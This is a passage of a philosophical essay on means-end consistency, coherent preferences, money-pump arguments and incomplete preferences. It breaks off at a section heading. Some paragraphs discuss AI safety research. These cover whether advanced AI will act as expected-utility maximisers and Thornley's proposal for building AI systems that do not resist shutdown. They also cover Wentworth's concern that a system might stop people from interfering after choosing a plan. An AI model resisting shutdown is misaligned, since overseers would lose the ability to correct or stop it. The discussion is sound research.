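Some philosophers think there are no separate instrumental desires for such a requirement to govern. Michael Smith holds that an instrumental desire is just a final desire and a belief about means, suitably related. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder call instrumental desires "mere manifestations" of a person's intrinsic desires and beliefs. Neil Sinhababu thinks the combination should not count as a desire.

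Gregory first objects that people can remember what they want without remembering why. A shopper can remember that she wants eggs and honey but forget what she planned to make with them. Gregory admits that the reductive view can explain this, because a final desire and a belief about means might together dispose her to think of honey in the shop. But he finds this explanation needlessly complicated.

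His main counterexample is someone who wants pleasure, believes that CoffeeWorld sells delicious coffee, and so wants to go there next week. A friend then tells him that the coffee is awful. He believes her, but treats this only as a fact of general interest. If asked about the coffee, he says that it is bad, but if asked whether he wants to go to CoffeeWorld next week, he still says yes. His desire to go has outlasted the belief that supported it, so the desire cannot consist in that belief and a wish for pleasure.

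The man does not seem to want to go to CoffeeWorld for its own sake, since he would probably drop his plan as soon as he put the two facts together. People do sometimes come to want a means for its own sake. Hubin imagines someone who has turned on so many taps to get a cool drink that she now has a basic desire to turn on taps. She would go on wanting to turn them on even if someone reminded her that she was not thirsty. In Hubin's view, whether a desire is instrumental depends on how it relates to the agent's present attitudes, whatever caused it. The man still has a desire, not only an intention, because the example works equally well if CoffeeWorld is in a distant country that he merely dreams of visiting.

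Another defence of the reductive view draws on Lewis's two maps of Princeton. The part of the man's mind that plans his week may still contain the belief that the coffee is good, while another part has taken in the bad news. His desire would then still have its supporting belief. One could check whether the old belief shows up elsewhere, for example if he tells a colleague that she must try the coffee next week. If it does not, Gregory's description is better.

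The requirement would hold either way. Even Smith must accept that a shopkeeper can want higher sales, know facts which imply that a new website layout would raise them, and be too tired to connect the desire with those facts. On the reductive view, she must connect the attitudes she already has, while on Gregory's view she must form a new one, and the man with the coffee must give up an old one.

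### Kolodny's doubt

The philosopher Niko Kolodny denies that people have any general reason to be consistent as such. Núñez describes philosophers, whom Bratman calls "myth theorists", who think rationality requires only responding correctly to one's reasons. Suppose a woman intends to catch tomorrow's ferry and believes that she must book today, but does not intend to book. If she has good enough reason to catch the ferry, she has reason to book, and her mistake is not intending to book. If she lacks good enough reason to catch the ferry, her mistake is intending to catch it. In both cases we can explain her mistake without mentioning consistency. Fink sets out, and then argues against, a similar view about belief, on which someone who believes both a statement and its denial must hold at least one of those beliefs against the evidence.

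This argument has trouble with optional ends. Suppose the woman has equally good reasons to spend Saturday at the beach or at a museum. She intends to go to the beach and knows that she will get there only if she takes the bus, but she doesn't intend to take it. Intending to go to the beach would be fine on its own, and so would not intending to take the bus, so the fault seems to lie in the combination. Kolodny's side could reply that, since she isn't going to take the bus, she has reason not to keep a plan that will fail. That is plausible for intentions, which take up time and attention, but less so for desires, since wishing to be at the beach takes up almost none of either.

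Kolodny argues that people feel pressure to be consistent because of what they believe about their reasons. On his account, the woman feels that she must book because she thinks she has good reason to catch the ferry. If he is right, consistency doesn't make her attitudes any more justified. If he is wrong, she is also required to change one of her attitudes when they conflict, but which one she should change still depends on her reasons.

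### Why a final end seems impossible to learn

The cook's reasons for wanting milk end at something she wants for its own sake, as do the reasons of Hume's man who exercised. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen turns this into a dilemma about learning, which he names after Hume. Suppose an agent revises a supposedly final end. If it did so because the end failed some standard, meeting that standard was its real final end all along. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary and the agent learned nothing.

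Nick Bostrom makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to get more of a reward signal. The program gets better at estimating what will bring reward, but what counts as reward stays fixed.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that an agent can correct an end by a standard only if it already had that standard as an end. A moral rationalist can deny this. A mathematician who finds a gap in her proof has a reason to withdraw it even if she does not care about the truth that day. Similarly, a miser might discover that hoarding money is not worth devoting his life to, and this might correct his final end without showing that he had secretly wanted something else. Rationalists then have to explain how he discovers such things. The alternative is to look for a standard within his existing attitudes.

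### Specification and overall coherence

Dickens's Scrooge starts out hoarding money and ends up spreading good cheer. One could say that he learned a better final end, or that he always wanted to be happy and learned a better means. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions. As Aristotle observed, people agree that happiness is the chief good without being clear about what it is.

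Specificationism, which Elijah Millgram has examined, is the view that people reason about ends partly by making them more specific. A woman who wants a good retirement may wonder whether that means living near her grandchildren or seeing the world. She is working out what her end is, rather than looking for a means to an end that is already definite or picking a new one at random. On Petersen's account, she should choose the version that fits best with everything else she wants and believes, and she may revise any of her desires or beliefs to make the whole set more coherent.

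Finding the best fit can be very difficult. Petersen compares it to planning the seating for a wedding, where each pair of guests has a score for how well they get on and the host looks for the highest total. With 40 guests at five tables of eight, there are about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways to divide them.

Petersen gives different accounts of how coherence escapes the dilemma. In 2016 he called it too formal to count as a goal. In *Machines learning values*, he suggests that maximal coherence may be the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable final goal. The second account accepts the first half of the dilemma, because the agent then has one end it never learns. It also makes coherence a strange thing to want, since someone who wanted nothing at all would never neglect a means to an end, and someone who gave up every wish as soon as it became difficult would almost never do so. Petersen calls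 this second failing "thinkful wishing", the counterpart of wishful thinking, and gives the example of deciding that grapes out of reach were never worth having.

He therefore denies that an agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake. The agent has to start with things it already wants, such as food. This makes the proposal more believable, but it also means that coherence justifies a final end only relative to those starting points.

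The starting points may also leave more than one coherent answer. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa once had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. According to a well-known story, when a colleague told him to apply his own theory, he answered that this was serious. Petersen invents scores for three of the things Raiffa might have cared about, and the totals depend on how much weight each one gets:

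| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Equal weights | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Coherence can rule out some weights. If Raiffa had twice turned down better jobs to stay near his friends, a low weight for culture would fit badly with his other choices. But several sets of weights may fit equally well, and then coherence gives no reason to prefer one. Raiffa and his wife did in fact do the calculation, with ten objectives, and then lived for a week as though the decision were final, to see how they slept. They were collecting new evidence about what they wanted, evidence that they had not got from checking how well their existing attitudes fit together.

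### A coherent Caligula

Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for action is already committed to being moral. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's 1999 reply that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximise suffering. We can imagine him wanting prisons because they cause misery and taxes because they pay for prisons. He has no false beliefs about his victims, and knows that their pain is as bad for them as his own is for him.

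Specificationism does not exclude him, because he may have begun with a vague wish for an unforgettable reign and specified it over the years in increasingly cruel ways, checking each time that the new version fitted his other attitudes.

A defender of coherence could say that real tyrants are never this consistent. Ancient writers report that the historical Caligula was devoted to his sister Drusilla. An emperor who loved his sister and wanted everyone to suffer would have conflicting desires, and he might resolve the conflict by coming to care about more people. But he could also resolve it by ceasing to love her. If he had built his whole life around cruelty, that would require fewer changes to his other attitudes.

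Besides coherence, Petersen relies on the claim that there is no sharp boundary between an agent's future self and other people. He argues that an agent still working out its final ends should notice this, and would then have to take other people's goals into account in settling its own. He thinks this comes close to ethical reasoning. He was writing about superintelligent machines, and put the chance that they would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. But Gibbard's Caligula has already worked out his final end. If someone convinced him that there was no deep difference between himself and other people, he could consistently conclude that his own suffering was worth promoting as well as theirs.

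### The man who turns on radios

Caligula's end is monstrous, but Quinn's radio man harms nobody. We can suppose that he is just as consistent, carrying spare batteries and choosing hotels with a radio in every room. If he has a final desire for radios to be on, Gregory's requirement implies that he should want the batteries. But since he gets no pleasure from the radios, it is hard to see what reason he has to buy them.

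The radio man's state moves him to turn radios on, but does not seem to justify doing so. This is a problem for the tradition that *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* calls Humean, in which desires both move people to act and help to justify what they do. Smithies and Weiss explain the case by arguing that a desire gives someone reasons only insofar as it is a disposition to have experiences such as attraction and aversion. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but not to feel attracted to doing so.

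A Humean can reply that the example depends on an unclear idea of desire. If the thought of radios playing pleases the man, he has an eccentric hobby, and buying batteries for it makes sense. If it does not, he has a compulsion rather than a desire, so he is not a counterexample to the view that desires give reasons. This reply is fairly convincing, but it implies that the justification comes from pleasure or attraction rather than consistency, since the man's behaviour is equally consistent in both cases.

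Attraction alone cannot justify a desire either. On Smithies and Weiss's account, Caligula's delight in suffering seems to give him some reason to build prisons. They could say that his victims' pain gives him far stronger reasons not to. Many people would still deny that his delight counts in favour of the prisons at all, and for them, whether a final end is justified depends partly on what is actually worth wanting.

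### How far an end justifies its means

When an agent has good reason for an end, the connection between end and means can justify wanting the means, though sometimes only weakly. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts an invitation, but if he accepts, he will probably never write the review. Suppose a review is worth 10, accepting and then failing to deliver is worth −5, and he would deliver one time in ten. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5. For his colleague Professor Dispatch, who would deliver nine times in ten, it is 8.5. Both have reason to want the review written, but only Dispatch should want to accept on balance.

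Consistency can also justify changing one's mind. The man who wants to visit CoffeeWorld should drop his plan once he remembers what his friend told him. Scrooge can justify spreading good cheer as a better version of the happy life he already wanted, but this gives him no reason to want a happy life in the first place. Caligula's prisons serve his final end as well as milk serves the cook's. She is better justified than he is only because she has a reason to want dinner.

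## Means-end consistency and coherent preference

The cook wants milk because she wants dinner, but she may also want to see a film that starts at seven. The requirement to want the means to her ends does not settle whether she prefers dinner or the film. Decision theorists start with preferences like this one. They call an agent's preferences coherent if its rankings of all its options, including the risky ones, satisfy certain formal axioms. An agent can have coherent preferences without means-end consistency, and vice versa, although the two can look alike.

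### The four axioms

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, published the best-known axioms in the 1940s. They apply to lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. In symbols, X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. If both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms in roughly this form:

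- Completeness: for all X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, also likes coffee at least as much as water. Independence means that if she strictly prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a ticket for coffee on heads and water on tails to a ticket for tea on heads and water on tails. The tickets differ only if the coin lands heads, so only that outcome should affect her preference. Continuity excludes infinitely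 large differences in value. Someone breaks this axiom if she prefers good coffee to bad coffee but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the good coffee instead.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. For example, if coffee has a utility of 1 and water 0, then tea has a utility of 0.7 for an agent that is indifferent between tea and a 0.7 chance of coffee, with water otherwise. A 0.8 chance of tea, again with water otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the agent must prefer a 0.6 chance of coffee on the same terms. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the preferences unchanged.

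The theorem does not show that anyone satisfies the axioms or ought to. It also does not imply that an agent calculates utilities, or that utility is an amount of pleasure. It puts no limit on what an agent may value, so Gibbard's coherent Caligula could satisfy the axioms as easily as the cook. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* goes further, pointing out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function.

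### How a means gets its value

Expected utility also provides a rule for valuing means. If u(o) is the utility of an outcome and P(o) is its probability if the agent takes means M, then

EU(M) = Σ P(o) × u(o).

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the rule a form that suits chains of means better. He assigned desirabilities to propositions, such as "I buy milk", so a means and its end have values of the same kind. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the different ways things might turn out, exactly one of which will happen. Then

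Des(M) = Σ P(Sᵢ | M) × Des(M and Sᵢ).

Suppose dinner is worth 10 to the cook and going without is worth 0. She thinks that if she buys milk, the sauce will work with probability 0.8, and that if the sauce works, the lasagne will succeed with probability 0.9. A sauce that works is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so buying milk is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. If her guests cancel and dinner no longer matters, the value of the milk falls too.

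Jeffrey's rule can also give value to things that are not means. Suppose a man believes that punctual people tend to have healthy hearts because the same calm temperament produces both. Being on time is then evidence that his heart is healthy, so the rule makes it more desirable, even though it does nothing for his heart. To value acts only as means, he has to use the probability that an act would *bring about* the result.

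### Two coffee shops

Omar prefers coffee to water, and when he chooses a shop he cares only about which drink he will get. He believes he has a 90% chance of getting coffee at shop A and a 60% chance at shop B, and that otherwise he will get water. He prefers to go to B.

If we list his options simply as coffee, water, shop A and shop B, there is nothing wrong with his preferences. He ranks coffee first, then shop B, then shop A, then water. He can compare any two items, and the ranking has no cycles, so we could represent it with the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1.

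The fault appears only when we describe the shops as lotteries that reflect Omar's beliefs. Shop A is then 0.9 coffee + 0.1 water, and shop B is 0.6 coffee + 0.4 water. We can model each shop as drawing one of ten numbered tickets, where A serves coffee on tickets 1 to 9 and B serves coffee only on tickets 1 to 6. The shops serve the same drink except on tickets 7, 8 and 9, where A serves coffee and B serves water. Since Omar prefers coffee to water, independence requires him to prefer A. If coffee has utility 1 and water has utility 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B.

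Omar could want to go to both shops, and so meet the simple requirement to want any known means to his end. His mistake is to prefer the less effective means when nothing else about the choice matters to him. He would not be making this mistake if he wrongly believed that shop B was more effective, or if he liked the music there.

### Two careers

*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) gives the example of Patricia, who is deciding whether to become an artist or a banker. Art would give her creative freedom, and banking would give her financial security and travel. Neither life seems better for her overall. They do not seem exactly equal either, because adding $1,000 to one salary would not make that life better than the other.

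Thornley calls Patricia's attitude a preferential gap, which completeness rules out, and contrasts it with indifference, which completeness allows. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

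An observer who made Patricia choose once would miss the gap, because she would have to pick something. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the data developers use to align AI systems with human values generally has this problem, because people comparing two answers must say which they prefer. Researchers can test an agent on all four axioms, as Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did with language models in *Sparks of Rationality*. But to detect gaps, they have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

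Suppose Patricia tosses a coin to choose between art and accounting, and becomes an artist. She rents a studio, and when two galleries offer to show her work, she picks the one more likely to sell it. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have studied for her accounting exams just as sensibly. She is means-end consistent in either case, but her preferences are incomplete, because she doesn't rank the two careers, even as equally good. Incompleteness differs from having conflicting desires, since people who want two incompatible things can usually still say which they want more.

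Neither kind of consistency implies the other without added assumptions. Omar's ranking is evidence of a means-end failure only if we describe his options by the outcomes he cares about, use his own probabilities and apply independence. Conversely, effective use of means implies a coherent ranking when an agent has one measurable aim. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert paid for the transplant and turned down ten such machines, he would save 29 fewer people for the same money. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to act as though he put a consistent price on a life, at least when his options are small compared with his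 budget. This reasoning does not apply to Patricia, because she has more than one aim and no exchange rate between them.

### The money pump

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that any agent with incoherent preferences will waste its means, whatever its aims are. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because it has more prestige for slightly less money. For the same reason, he prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. The dean charges him $20 to exchange A for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The academic is back at contract A with $60 less, and the dean can repeat the three trades.

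He would avoid this loss if he knew the dean's plan and thought ahead. He would foresee that once he held B he would pay to go back to A, so accepting B would really mean ending up with A and less money. He prefers C to that, so he would stop at C. But Gustafsson describes another series of offers that catches him even if he knows all of them in advance. He starts with A, and the series ends as soon as he accepts an offer:

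1. The dean offers to leave him with A in return for $20.
2. If he refuses, the dean offers him B in exchange for A.
3. If he refuses again, the dean offers him C in exchange for A.

At the third offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A. So at the second offer he is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer he is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays the $20 at once, though he could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer.

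The argument works only if he knows the whole series, because losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force such a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. This assumption is reasonable for perfect rationality but less useful for predicting real agents, who may never meet such a dean.

### Do money pumps force complete preferences?

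A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way that the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, however much she values oranges.

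Yudkowsky regards such examples as part of a large family of coherence theorems. Their general idea, according to Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, is that an agent must be following dominated strategies if we cannot view it as having one consistent preference ordering. Some writers on AI safety have inferred that a sufficiently advanced AI would behave as though it maximised expected utility.

Thornley replies that there is no such theorem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its main successors do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. So a defender of the general claim needs a separate argument that agents with preferential gaps will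 waste resources.

The obvious argument is another money pump. Suppose Patricia has an offer of an artist's post with a $1,000 grant, and a recruiter offers to exchange it for a banker's job. She cannot rank the two, so she may accept. He then offers to exchange the banker's job for the same artist's post without the grant. She cannot rank those two options either, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she has lost $1,000.

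But Patricia's preferences don't force her to accept either exchange. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the post with the grant, she would refuse the post without it and stay in banking. Thornley shows that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness. It also never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out how she will respond to them.

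Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump does not work. His own argument for completeness uses a longer series of offers. Suppose Patricia has the artist's post, and that differences of $100 or $200 do not help her to rank it against the banker's job. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. She can pay $100 to keep the post.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $200 to keep it.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange it for the banker's job.
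4. If she refuses that too, she can exchange it for the banker's job and pay $100, or keep it for nothing.

She might accept or refuse the fourth offer, because she cannot rank the two outcomes. So refusing the third offer risks leaving her with the banker's job and $100 less, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the banker's job. Gustafsson concludes that she must accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the post less $200 and the banker's job, and again might choose either. So refusing the first offer risks leaving her with the post less $200, and cannot lead to anything she prefers to the post less $100. She therefore pays $100 for a post she could have kept without paying.

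Thornley's policy would protect her here too. She would not pay $200 after refusing to pay $100, and she would not take the banker's job at a loss of $100 after refusing it. So she can turn down the first offer knowing that she will end up with either the post or the banker's job and will have paid nothing.

Gustafsson objects that the policy makes Patricia's present choice depend on options that are no longer available. He holds that only the options she still has should guide her, and that an option she turned down earlier is a sunk cost. The objection has some force, because the policy can lead her to treat two identical pairs of options differently. But she has an ordinary means-end reason to adopt the policy, since she wants to keep her money and the policy is an effective way to do that. An agent that is good at choosing means could therefore keep its preferential gaps and still avoid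 the losses that were supposed to make it give them up.

The dispute also affects the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. For continuity, Gustafsson himself finds only something close to a money pump. His argument against cycles, such as the academic's, does not assume completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers require only that a person could complete their incomplete preferences without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Patricia could do this by ranking either career above the other, but the academic could not, because his cycle would remain.

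### Behaving as if the ranking were complete

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated plans, even under uncertainty, by following a rule he proposes called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Agents therefore do not need complete preferences to avoid dominated plans, though the proofs do not show that real agents will follow the rule.

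Petersen then considers whether such a rule would gradually make an agent behave as though its preferences were complete. He describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference for hay when it started. If an agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices may close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that there is a permanent limit to this.

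In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth objects that the agent completes its preferences all at once by picking a plan. He is interested in Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Wentworth argues that safe shutdown depends on how the system acts after it has picked a plan, when it might stop anyone from interfering. Petersen agrees that gaps alone would not make a system safe to shut down, and says that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions.

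Petersen answers the more general point by considering repeated choices. Suppose Patricia can choose between the banker's job and the artist's post with a grant, and picks banking. If she preferred banking, she would pick it every time, but on another day she might pick the post. If she were indifferent, she would have to prefer banking to the post *without* the grant, but she might pick that post over banking as well. No complete ranking fits all these choices. But most people choose a career only once or twice, so someone who saw only Patricia's actual life might never find evidence that her preferences are incomplete.

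### An argument without a money pump

Tarsney and colleagues argue against incomparability without relying on any exchange of money. Suppose a father cannot rank the two careers for his twins any better than Patricia can for herself. He has to choose between two schemes that depend on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Scheme 1 | Scheme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Anna an artist, Ben a banker | Both artists, each with an extra $1,000 |
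| Tails | Anna a banker, Ben an artist | Both bankers |

Under either scheme, each twin has an even chance of each career, but under scheme 2 the artist's life comes with more money. Scheme 2 therefore seems better for each twin, and so better overall. Yet if the careers are incomparable, no possible result of scheme 2 seems better than any possible result of scheme 1. Together, these judgments conflict with the principle Tarsney and colleagues call "Negative Dominance", which says that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than at least one of the other's.

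A common way to represent incomplete preferences is with several utility functions, so that the father prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher on all of them. Suppose one function assigns 20 to an artist's life and 12 to a banker's, the other reverses these numbers, and the $1,000 adds 1 on both. Scheme 1 gives the twins a total of 32 on both functions, however the coin lands. Scheme 2 gives either 42 on the first function and 26 on the second, or 24 on the first and 40 on the second, for an average of 33 on each. The father therefore prefers scheme 2, although neither of its outcomes beats 32 on both functions.

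Tarsney and colleagues are concerned with which lottery is better, whereas Harvey Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves a related result about preferences. If an agent has gaps in its preferences over a rich enough range of options, it cannot satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues think that people who accept incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance. That seems reasonable in the father's case, because he can say exactly why he prefers scheme 2, which is that it gives each of his children a better chance.

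### Defining desires by preferences

So far we have taken Omar's beliefs and desires as given and asked whether his preferences fit them. In 1926, Frank Ramsey worked in the opposite direction, inferring beliefs and desires from preferences. Suppose a woman prefers coffee to water and does not care how a coin lands for its own sake. If she is indifferent between a bet that gives her coffee on heads and water on tails and a bet that gives her the reverse, Ramsey takes her to think heads and tails equally likely. If she likes tea exactly as much as either bet, its value to her is halfway between those of coffee and water. Ramsey could then use these values to measure her other beliefs. For example, if she likes tea exactly as much as a bet that gives her coffee if it rains and water if it does not, she assigns rain a probability of one half.

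In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts. Philosophers have defined a person's desires as the utilities that these theorems assign. David Lewis also used expected utility to define desire, but only as one of several constraints on interpreting Karl.

Whether we can find a fault in Omar's choice of means depends on whether we use his preferences to define his beliefs. He prefers shop B, so an interpreter who knew only his preferences would conclude that he thinks B is more likely to serve coffee, and on that reading he has made no mistake. To find a fault, the interpreter needs separate evidence of what he believes, such as his saying that A hardly ever runs out.

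Another difficulty is that many sets of probabilities and utilities may represent the same preferences. Some of this is harmless. If Robert accepts every project that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, we could say that he values a life at $510,000 or at $590,000. He was never offered anything in between. But other differences concern what the agent wants. Suppose a woman is willing to pay a certain amount today for an ice cream tomorrow, and does not know what the weather will be:

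| | Hot day: probability × utility | Cold day: probability × utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 |
| Second interpretation | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 5 |

On the first interpretation, she thinks hot and cold weather equally likely, but wants ice cream four times as much when it is hot. On the second, she wants it equally in any weather, but thinks hot weather four times as likely as cold. If we adjust the utilities of everything else in the same proportions, she would make the same choices on either interpretation. Savage's theorem picks out a single probability function only if we assume that the weather does not affect how much she values things. In Jeffrey's theory, too, preferences are generally compatible with more than one probability function, as Steele and Stefánsson (2025) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*.

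Even a unique result might not describe her mind. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, notes that the theorems don't show that the probabilities they construct match a person's real degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reject using the theorems both to define degrees of belief and utilities and to justify maximising expected utility.

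Real people also break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people do so. They prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options, so these preferences break independence. No utility function represents them exactly, yet the people who have them obviously want money.

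Lewis can deal with these problems better than someone who relies on preferences alone. He requires only an approximate fit, so Allais's subjects can still have desires. His interpreter also has to ask what beliefs the woman's experience would have led her to form. If half the days she has seen at this time of year were hot, and she has no reason to expect tomorrow to be different, the first interpretation is better, so she wants ice cream more in the heat.

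## Whether any behaviour can be read as consistent

Two interpretations fitted the woman's choice of ice cream, and her experience of the weather showed which was right. A broader objection is that an interpreter can find a goal to fit any behaviour. If so, no creature could fail the consistency condition, and interpretationists would rule out no creature by denying goals to those whose behaviour has no pattern.

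Suppose a robot alternates between stepping left and right for twenty steps. With two options each time, it could have produced any of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the history it did produce and 0 to every other. By that standard, the robot did as well as it could. Its supposed preferences also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because it prefers whichever lottery gives a higher chance of that history. It even seems means-end consistent, since it takes every step needed to produce the one history it values.

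The same trick works for the other 1,048,575 histories, and for the week in which Ruth locked her bread in a safe and then watered it, which is why AI Impacts could say that any history fits some utility function. But such a function is a poor explanation. An observer has to list all twenty steps to write it down, so it is as long as the list and adds nothing to it. The observer also can't use it to predict what the robot would do if someone pushed it off course at step six, because every continuation would then be worth 0. The observer could instead award a point for each step on which the robot does what it would in fact do in those circumstances, but that would require a complete list of what it would do in all circumstances.

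Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this kind of construction against the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument as saying that any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. The comment calls this "technically sound" but incomplete. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, and takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The academic who paid the dean $60 for nothing is clearly under some such force, since he has a reason to get rid of the cycle in his preferences. But he has that reason because he already cares about money.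 If the robot values only its exact history, it loses nothing by pacing. Shah is right that coherence alone does not make an agent care about outcomes in the ordinary sense.

### How finely to describe an outcome

The robot's utility function works because it treats every history as a different outcome. John Broome examined a similar approach to ordinary preferences. He imagined a man called Maurice, whose preferences seem to run in a circle. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he prefers mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

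Maurice can reply that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down the mountains, but not if he has turned down Rome. If we count these as separate outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular. He ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home instead of mountaineering.

The academic could use the same defence, saying that contract A is one outcome when the alternative is B and another when the alternative is C. If everyone may do this, nobody's preferences can violate transitivity. Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is plausibly such a difference, whereas the mere availability of another contract is not. Preferences can then violate transitivity, but only given a judgement about what it is rational to care about. A Humean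 who thinks that no final end is irrational cannot easily accept that judgement.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes more broadly that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Suppose her host offers slices of 100 and 120 grams, and she takes the smaller. When he adds a 150-gram slice, she takes the 120-gram one. Her choices violate a standard axiom, contraction consistency, which requires someone who picks an option from a large set to pick it again from any smaller set that contains it. Both choices are mistakes if she wants as much cake as possible, but not if she wants as much as she can have without taking the largest slice.

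*Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (Sen, 2012) accepts practical reasons for continuing to use axioms of internal consistency, but argues that any defence of them needs an external reference. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) responds by defining rational choice relative to a norm. In the guest's case, the norm removes the largest slice, and she then picks the best of what remains. Her choices can then be tested again, because she would fail if she took the 100-gram slice when all three were on offer. But the observer has to know the norm in advance, since allowing a new norm for each choice would make any choice rational again.

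### Goals and competence

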